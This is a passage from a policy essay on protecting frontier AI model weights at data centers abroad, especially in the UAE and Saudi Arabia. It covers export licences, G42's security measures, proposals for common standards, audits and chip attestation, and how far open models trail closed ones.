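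In March 2026, the Commerce Department was considering similar terms for other countries. A draft plan would have required anyone installing 200,000 or more GB300 chips in one country to invest in the United States, and the host government to give national security assurances. Buyers of smaller but still substantial numbers could have faced inspections, which could have covered the protection of weights if the department had asked for it.

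Investment terms might still protect weights indirectly. The UAE now has more to lose if its government steals a developer's weights, because the United States could freeze Emirati assets. The hypothetical host in the earlier example could accept a lax standard because it bore only a small share of the harm from a theft. A host with hundreds of billions of dollars invested in the developer's home country would risk more. But this threat deters only the host's government, not Chinese spies or criminal gangs, and only if someone can prove the government was responsible.

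### Chips without licences

The United States relaxed its export controls on the UAE on 10 July 2026. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) lets Emirati government agencies and approved companies receive advanced AI chips without a licence. *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (Mondaq) lists the approved American companies as Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. G42 and its cloud company, Core42, are also approved, but only for 270 days. By 6 April 2027, they must become American companies or apply to stay on the list.

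Other companies can apply for approval too. BIS decides case by case, considering national security, foreign policy and the applicant's record of following the rules, and it aims to review each request within 30 days. Controls on particular users and uses still apply to everyone. The November 2026 rule kept the licence requirement for companies in the UAE that BIS has not approved.

BIS justified the change by citing the UAE's help in the war with Iran, its trade with the United States and its investments there, which BIS valued at more than $1 trillion. It also praised the UAE's export control system and its commitment to protecting sensitive technology. BIS keeps an export control officer in the country to watch for goods that buyers might divert elsewhere. The agency's explanation of the rule includes no condition on protecting model weights.

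Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* says that G42 plans to become an American company, owned mostly by American investors. This would give the United States more authority over G42's directors, but the data centers would remain in the UAE and their staff would still live under Emirati law. Sheikh Tahnoon might also keep a good deal of influence even with a minority stake, depending partly on who could appoint the managers.

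No other country in the Middle East, including Saudi Arabia, has the UAE's new status, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*. The United States can therefore still attach security conditions to individual licences for Saudi Arabia, but it has given up its most routine opportunity to do so for the approved companies in the UAE.

### What exists so far

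Only a small part of the Abu Dhabi campus is close to opening. Khazna, the G42 company building it, told Khaleej Times in August 2026 that two 100-megawatt buildings were enclosed and that it was installing equipment inside (*Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict*, 2026). In October, El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described this first phase as almost finished. The first chips had arrived by May, according to the UAE's ambassador in Washington.

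These two buildings will provide 4% of the planned five gigawatts. By The National's estimate, the full campus would use about a quarter as much electricity as the whole UAE did in 2025, so most of it can't open until the country builds more power stations. That leaves time to design stronger protection, such as shielding, into the later buildings.

Microsoft has its own data centers in the UAE. It plans to spend more than $7.9 billion there between 2026 and 2029, which will bring its total since 2023 to $15.2 billion, according to *Inside the UAE's $30 bn AI bet* (2026), a promotional article in Khaleej Times.

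Saudi Arabia's plans are larger but less advanced. Its communications minister said in September 2026 that the kingdom was working with companies to develop more than 14 gigawatts of computing capacity. Arab News' *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital, market access* reports that he offered AI companies capacity, money and customers. He didn't list security, though he mentioned working with Silicon Valley on trust.

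### What G42's security measures protect

G42 calls its measures "gold-standard" and says it designed them to exceed the conditions of its licences. It was describing protection against anyone diverting chips to China or misusing them. Semafor lists the main measures, some of which would also help to protect weights:

| Measure | Effect on diversion or misuse of chips | Effect on theft of weights |
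|---|---|---|
| Hardware only from Western countries | Little | Lowers the risk of a Chinese backdoor |
| Screening of customers | Keeps out prohibited users | Little |
| Screening of staff and visitors, with no Chinese nationals employed | Makes smuggling harder | Lowers some insider risk |
| Servers separate from cameras and cooling systems | Little | Closes one route for hackers |
| Encryption that meets a US standard, FIPS 140-2 | None | Protects stored copies from anyone without the key |
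| Constant monitoring of computing use | Could reveal a customer training a dangerous model | Could reveal unusual activity |

FIPS 140-2 is a general US government standard for encryption products, and a newer version has replaced it, although Semafor calls the encryption "military-level". The monitoring helps enforce limits on training, but it also lets a state-linked operator see quite a lot about what its customers are doing, which a developer might not want.

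The list does not include limits on how much data can leave, a requirement that two people approve access to weights, or a way to hide weights from the operator. G42 may have some of these measures without having mentioned them. Going by this description, its data centers have parts of SL3, but an outsider could not conclude that they reach it. The United States was asking about China, so it is unsurprising that none of the listed measures would stop the UAE's own government.

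### Whether frontier weights are in the Gulf

Some closed weights are probably in the Gulf already. In November 2025, Smith wrote that Microsoft was using chips in the UAE to give customers access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Since a model runs only where its weights are, this implies that copies of the weights were in the country. It doesn't show which versions Microsoft was running or how well it protected them.

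Stargate UAE could hold many more copies. According to Reuters, Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the finished cluster will have enough capacity to connect every government agency and business in the UAE to the world's most advanced AI models. The UAE's ambassador said in Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026) that the campus could serve roughly half the world's population. Serving that many people with frontier models from Abu Dhabi would take a very large number of copies, though data centers elsewhere could do some of the work.

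xAI is working with Humain to deploy its Grok model and build large-scale computing infrastructure in Saudi Arabia. Deploying a model in a country usually means running it there, although a company could also sell access from abroad.

These statements are about access and services, and none commits a developer to keep its newest weights in the Gulf or to protect them to a particular security level. OpenAI told Reuters that it was making "good progress" on infrastructure in the UAE, which leaves open whether it will use the site for unreleased models. Customers and governments would learn a lot if each developer said which models it would run there and which it would keep in its home country.

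### Whether the deals raised or lowered security

G42's history is some of the best evidence against a race to the bottom. To get American chips, it gave up Chinese partners and suppliers, screened its staff and separated its systems. In return, it got licences and Microsoft's investment under the Biden administration. The UAE met a higher standard because it badly wanted what the United States had. Much of this comes from G42's own account, but the break with Chinese companies did cost it business.

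Critics say Washington later asked for less. One of them, Michael Sobolik of the conservative Hudson Institute, spoke to the Wall Street Journal in July 2026 for the article that Hindustan Times republished. He said the UAE had been a great partner against Iran but had not necessarily shown that it could "keep a data center secure". An American official had argued that fighting beside the United States proved the UAE reliable, but a loyal ally's data center can still employ a spy.

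The order of events gives the critics some support. In October 2025, G42 was still waiting for chips, although it already had its "gold-standard" measures and, in Semafor's view, few ways left to improve them. Nine months later, it could buy chips without a licence. The public explanations for that change are mostly about the war, trade and investment, and none describes a new security measure at G42's data centers. The November 2025 approvals did have security requirements attached, and G42 may have given stronger assurances in private, but outsiders can't check those assurances.

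There is also a dispute over whether the president has a conflict of interest. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family had recently started. Trump later reported receiving $263 million from the sale. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democratic member of Congress, said the arrangement "smells like" an illegal exchange of money for favours. The White House denies any conflict of interest. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, said he had not discussed chips for the UAE with the Trump family or the company's executives.

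The United States, as the supplier, relaxed its checks on the approved companies for diplomatic and economic reasons. The deals do not show that the UAE made its data centers less secure, or that the UAE and Saudi Arabia lowered weight security to compete with each other. G42 would be taking a risk if it weakened security before its approval runs out. If hosts learn that they can get chips by offering investment or military help, they will have less reason to compete on security.

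If G42 has to apply again because of the April 2027 deadline, BIS could make approval depend on how G42 protects weights, and could ask for evidence from someone other than G42. G42 won't need to apply if it becomes an American company before then.

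## How a common minimum could be set and checked

Any evidence that BIS demanded from G42 would cover one company in one country, and a developer could still put its next copy of the weights somewhere with weaker requirements. A minimum can stop governments from undercutting one another only if it applies to many hosts at once and outsiders can check who meets it.

### Five ways to set a minimum

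| Approach | Who would enforce it | Main cost | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared technical standard | Nobody, until a law, licence or contract refers to it | Writing it, updating it and building to it | It goes out of date, or companies do the minimum on paper |
| Security terms in chip licences | The chip supplier's government | Lost sales, and inspectors abroad | Buyers find other chips, or the supplier waives the terms |
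| Market access for certified countries only | Regulators in the market | Fewer services for customers, and trade disputes | Regulators go easy on allies |
| Purchasing and insurance conditions | Customers and insurers | Higher prices and premiums | Developers find less careful customers |
| Agreement among host countries | The hosts, or a joint agency | Inspections, and investment that a lax host might have won | Members cheat, or an outsider undercuts them all |

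The last four approaches all need the first, because a licence or a treaty has to refer to some description of adequate protection.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposes phasing in a security standard for AI data centers. Its paper *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, recommends starting with current best practice and then adding levels strong enough to stop skilled state attackers. Governments could build the standard into purchasing and export rules, and operators could use it to show investors, insurers and customers how secure they are. For the United States, IAPS proposes that NIST draft it with the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and industry.

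Phasing should make a standard easier for several countries to accept, because the first phase would require little that good operators don't already do. RAND's 262 controls for SL3 could supply much of that phase. But IAPS points out that security features are simpler and cheaper to include from the start than to add later. Companies are building now, and a site that met the first phase in 2027 might need new walls to meet the second. Governments could avoid some of this rebuilding by publishing the later building requirements early, even if they don't enforce them for years.

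The later phases also depend on research that companies have little reason to pay for. IAPS asks governments to fund work on side-channel attacks, in which a thief infers secrets from a chip's power use or electromagnetic signals. Independent researchers find these attacks hard to study because chip designs are secret.

Chip export licences could enforce a standard quickly, because the supplier's government can refuse shipments to a site that fails it. The AI Diffusion Rule would have done something like this. A second attempt could judge each site by its security, regardless of where its owner is based. The United States would first have to require licences for countries that don't now need them, such as Kenya, and pay for inspectors there. The UAE's exemption of July 2026 shows how this approach can fail even when the supplier's government has most of the leverage, because that government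 may care more about something else than about enforcing the standard.

### Certified countries

A government with a large market has leverage over sites that it neither hosts nor supplies. The US aviation regulator, for example, assesses whether other countries' regulators meet international safety standards, and airlines from a country that fails can't add flights to the United States. Similarly, the EU could require developers that sell a model in Europe to keep its weights in countries whose inspectors the EU has approved. The rule would apply to sites outside Europe, and local inspectors would check them.

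The condition would have to cover every copy of the model, including those that serve customers elsewhere. Otherwise a developer could serve Europeans from a well-guarded site in Germany and keep an identical copy at a badly guarded site abroad. Certification also covers a country's regulator, so a careless site might pass because other sites in that country are well run. And the regulators who grant certification might hesitate to fail a close ally or a big trading partner.

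In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a related scheme in which an international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, would certify each country's rules for frontier AI. Countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips. The first steps would be to register chips by unique identifier and then randomly audit who holds them.

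Belfield thinks this is practical because the AI supply chain depends on so few companies. Many steps have only one to three suppliers worldwide, while each item on the main list of controlled nuclear goods has between six and 59. But the scheme depends on frontier AI continuing to need enormous amounts of computing, and Belfield says that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would weaken the case for the scheme. It could also take years or decades to build. Its main limit for securing weights is that a certified country could have good rules for training models but poor rules for guarding their weights, unless the agency checked both.

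### Buyers and insurers

Customers can set terms without waiting for a treaty. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend that governments require audits when they buy frontier AI, with the strictest requirements for uses such as health and defence. They also want governments to buy only from developers that carry explicit insurance for AI risks, and to settle whether insurers may exclude those risks from ordinary policies.

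Insurance would make a lax site more expensive, but only in proportion to the losses the insurer has to pay. In the earlier example, an insurer covering only the developer's own loss would need to charge about $1.8 billion more to cover the lax site. If the law made the developer pay for all the harm, the difference would be $9 billion.

Insurance would work much better alongside liability for stolen weights. Even then, few insurers could pay out $100 billion, and victims might struggle to prove that an attacker had used a stolen copy.

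### An agreement among hosts

An agreement among hosts is the most direct way to address a race to the bottom, but each member would be tempted to cheat. In the earlier example of two competing hosts, a country that relaxed its standard while the other stayed strict gained $1.73 billion. To deter cheating, the fine multiplied by the chance of detection must exceed that gain. If inspectors caught half of all violations, a fine of about $3.5 billion would be enough. If they caught one in ten, the fine would have to be more than $17 billion, nearly the value of the whole project.

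Retaliation might deter cheating even where fines don't. Suppose the other country responds to cheating by being lax on every later project. The cheating country then loses $0.45 billion each time, so the threat deters it only if the two expect to compete for at least four more projects of this size. That seems plausible for Saudi Arabia and the UAE, but much less so for a country that is likely to get only one large data center.

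A third country could also take the project from both by staying outside the agreement. Members would therefore want the backing of a chip supplier or a large market, so that a country would lose more than it gained by staying out.

### What other industries learned

The United States has decades of experience making private companies guard things whose loss would mostly hurt other people. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, compares American compliance regimes in areas including nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health care, payment cards and government contracting. It gives the number of regimes as seven, although its overview lists eight. The study also draws on earlier literature and on interviews with 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, held between January and March 2025.

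The study found little public data on how secure the regulated companies are, so it drew no firm conclusions about which regime protects best. It also included interviews with relatively few current employees of AI developers. It is therefore more useful for identifying how regimes fail than for choosing the best one.

Nuclear power has the strongest penalty, because nobody can run a plant without a licence and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can suspend or revoke it. Operators also report security events and performance figures to the commission, which directs inspectors towards plants with repeated or serious problems. A host country could license data centers in the same way, though its threat to close a data center would be less convincing if the country had spent years trying to attract it.

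Security rules for chemical sites applied only to those that held certain quantities of dangerous chemicals. Because these sites differ from one another, regulators gave them 18 objectives, such as deterring theft and controlling access, and let each site propose its own measures. Officials then checked that the plans were good enough. This approach would suit data centers quite well, since a site in a desert and one in a city need different fences. But officials went more than a decade without updating the programme's cybersecurity guidance, and the programme's legal authority expired in 2023, so nobody can now enforce the rules.

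In health care, companies mostly checked themselves at first. When federal officials audited a sample, they found that many organisations lacked basic safeguards for patients' electronic records. The rules cover more than a million organisations, yet the number of investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023 and was down to 60 at one point. The Defense Department also let contractors certify their own cybersecurity. Its 2019 audits found basic protections missing, such as multifactor authentication, and many contractors now need an outside assessment.

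These failures suggest it is risky for the SL5 standard to rely on a company's own security chief to certify its buildings. But very few companies hold frontier weights, so 60 good inspectors could cover most of them.

Outside checks can fail too. Researchers found that some scanners used to certify companies that handle payment cards missed known weaknesses. The federal programme for approving cloud services was so slow that some agencies used unapproved ones. A host country whose inspectors fell behind would face similar pressure to let a developer with finished buildings and idle chips start operating before it had been inspected.

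The electricity case is closest to the problem of one weak site, because one careless utility can endanger a whole grid. After a major blackout in 1965, the industry set up voluntary standards, which some companies didn't fully follow. Congress made the standards enforceable in 2005, two years after a larger blackout. Host countries have no shared legislature that could do the same.

### Four options for AI developers

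Mitch and colleagues used these lessons to sketch four ways of governing AI security in the United States. The ratings are their own judgements.

| Option | Who would run it | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards for high-risk developers | A new institute in the Commerce Department | High | High | High |
| Approval for federal use | The agency that runs FedRAMP | Medium | Medium | Medium |
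| Industry certification | A consortium of developers | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Each developer | Low | Low | Low |

The researchers see a stronger case for mandatory rules if policymakers think frontier AI could cause a catastrophe. If policymakers expect smaller harms, a consortium or voluntary cooperation may be enough.

Under the mandatory option, the top tier would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers would have to submit a security plan designed to stop state attackers. They would also have to accept inspections and government penetration tests, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Fines for the worst violations would start at $10 million and could grow by $5 million a day, up to a limit such as 2% of annual revenue. The regulator could also halt training or deployment.

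The power to halt work matters more than the fines. By the Carnegie Endowment's figures, each day of delay would cost a one-gigawatt site about $15 million, so its developer might prefer to keep the site running and pay fines of $5 million a day.

The second option reaches only developers that want the government as a customer, and overly strict terms could deter them. A consortium could apply one set of rules at its members' sites in every country without a treaty. But it would rely on peer pressure and publicity, and companies may not join a body that would publicly name them for breaking its rules.

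### How an outsider could check a site

Developers and operators have a good reason to limit inspectors' access, since a full description of a site's defences would help a thief. But secrecy also hides weak security, which is a bad reason to limit access. Several methods could give outsiders evidence of a site's security without giving them the weights or the security plans.

An auditor can look at confidential records and publish only the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team see the most sensitive material on site, under a strict non-disclosure agreement, and using AI to summarise records that are too sensitive to share. The developer's board, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report, and the public would get a redacted version.

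The same paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rate how much confidence an audit deserves. They are separate from SL1 to SL5, which rate the protection itself, so a site could have an AAL-1 audit of its SL3 defences. AAL-1 is the best of current practice and relies heavily on what the company provides. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, take fewer of the company's statements on trust and examine the company as a whole. The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, and only at AAL-4 could auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

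A common minimum that relied on today's audits would detect negligence more reliably than deliberate deception. An AAL-2 audit might well reveal that a Kenyan site holding weights from abroad had stopped replacing its guards, but it would be less likely to expose an operator that was helping the local intelligence service hide a monitoring device.

Auditors also have to stay independent of the companies that pay them. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and a body to oversee the auditors. They want findings to expire when the audited systems change. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess or insure AI and could gain from more auditing, but the health and defence cases show the risk of companies checking their own work.

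Penetration testers try to break in to find weaknesses that paperwork misses. Mitch and colleagues suggest American government testers for the top tier. Kenya might reasonably object to foreign intelligence staff attacking a building in Nairobi, so private testers acceptable to both countries would be easier to arrange. For the test, the developer could replace the real weights with a dummy file of the same size, and the testers could report how much of it they got out before someone stopped them.

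Chips can supply some evidence without a visit. The French developer could pass the signed attestation results from its Kenyan chips to a regulator without revealing the weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains how chips could also prove roughly where they are. Servers in known places send a chip a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and answers from another place.

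These tools are still immature. In September 2026, the company OPAQUE offered an open standard for locking weights to approved hardware, but its public demonstration used synthetic evidence rather than evidence from real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). Attestation also can't show whether guards are doing their jobs.

Physical inspections could start immediately. Inspectors could count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left the building. Scher and Thiergart emphasise that such access can often replace technology that isn't ready. But the host has to agree to let inspectors in, so a chip supplier or developer should get inspection rights in writing before construction starts, while it can still take the project elsewhere.

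Staff may notice problems that inspectors miss. The RAND study recommends protecting whistleblowers, as do Scher and Thiergart. Protecting them would be harder at a foreign site. For example, a technician in Kenya who reported the operator to a French regulator would still be subject to Kenyan law.

### Why monitoring depends on containment

Governments may eventually want to check how a model is used as well as who can steal it. For example, an agreement might forbid using frontier models to attack power grids. Scher and Thiergart point out that monitoring a model's use requires knowing about every running copy. One approach they find promising is to keep the weights inside a data center with strong security and monitor that center closely.

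If a thief takes one copy, inspectors can watch every official site perfectly and still miss the attack. They could look for the chips running the stolen copy, but running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. This kind of agreement therefore requires containment, even between governments that don't care about a developer's profits.

Limits on data transfer could make monitoring easier as well as making weights harder to steal. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to anything else. The slow link can carry text answers, but not the huge updates that chips exchange when many groups train a model together. An inspector could confirm the wiring without reading any code. This might let a Gulf site serve customers while assuring the United States that the site wasn't training a frontier model.

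They also mention that the United States would not need an international agreement, at least for a while, if chip controls and very strong security for weights preserved its lead, because it could then govern frontier AI through its own laws. That looks harder now that a Chinese developer publishes models only months behind the best American ones.

### Large firms, slower research and poorer countries

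Critics of a high common standard can point to the defence industry, where many small businesses say security rules keep them out. A company with 30 employees may have nobody to write a security plan. Small health care providers had similar trouble with risk assessments.

This is less of a problem for frontier weights, because a company that can afford to train a frontier model can also afford guards. Belfield expects the rules to apply to five to ten companies, for which compliance would be a small part of total costs. A threshold based on training computation would exempt smaller developers if governments set it high enough. The mandatory option in the RAND study would not exempt them, since even developers in its lowest tier, which covers models trained with fewer than 10²³ operations, would have to register and meet baseline controls.

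The concern about research is stronger at SL4 and SL5, where the measures would change researchers' daily work. Mitch and colleagues also warn that strict rules could help competitors in countries that may not have them, such as China. But most copies in foreign data centers serve customers. A minimum of about SL3 for those copies would barely affect research at home, and governments could set separate, stricter rules for training sites.

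Poorer countries could lose more from a common minimum. Kenya, for example, might fail certification because it had no trained inspectors, even if its data center was excellent. Neighboring countries could share an inspectorate, or developers could pay accredited outside assessors to certify individual sites. Belfield's agency would also have a duty to spread access to AI and its benefits. Without such help, a common minimum could mostly protect the business of countries that already have data centers.

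### Whether a published standard helps attackers

A thief who reads a standard learns which defences to expect. If every site follows the same detailed instructions, one flaw could also leave all of them vulnerable.

Publication is most dangerous when it reveals a particular weakness before defenders have fixed it. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 test in which the open model GLM-5.3 used public security fixes that had not yet reached Firefox users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

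A rule that two people must approve any transfer of weights reveals much less, because an attacker still has to find and corrupt both. Governments can publish objectives and keep each site's plan secret, as auditors would under Brundage and colleagues' proposal. Objectives also let sites choose different equipment, which reduces the damage from a single flaw. Keeping the whole standard secret would make it very hard for other countries, insurers or customers to use.

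### How much containment buys as open models catch up

If anyone can soon download an equally good model, an expensive common minimum protects very little. Recent estimates put the gap at between three and seven months, depending on what they measure:

| Comparison | Date | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Best open model, general ability | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Best American open model, general ability | 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
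| Best open model, cyber ability | 16 October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Average since January 2026, general ability | 29 May 2026 | 4 months |

The first two figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), and the others from Epoch AI. The best open model in December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. When its weights came out on 4 November, it matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached only 64 days earlier. The lag then grew by a day each day because no better open model appeared.

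Raschka compares only models the public can use, and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A thief who took unreleased weights could therefore gain a longer lead than these figures suggest. The cyber gap is also about twice the latest general gap, so an exemption like the one in the EU's Code could end protection too early if it relied on average scores.

Six months is long enough to be useful, because software companies could use a closed model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers had anything as capable. But containment can't recall models that are already public, and the Firefox test shows that open models can already do serious damage. The case for a common minimum therefore depends on what the next closed models can do and whether developers keep publishing open models close behind them.

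A shorter lead also allows a looser cap on outgoing data. If a compressed 250-gigabyte copy of the weights has to stay out of reach for only 93 days instead of a year, the cap can rise from about 63 to about 250 kilobits per second, which leaves about four times as much bandwidth for legitimate use.
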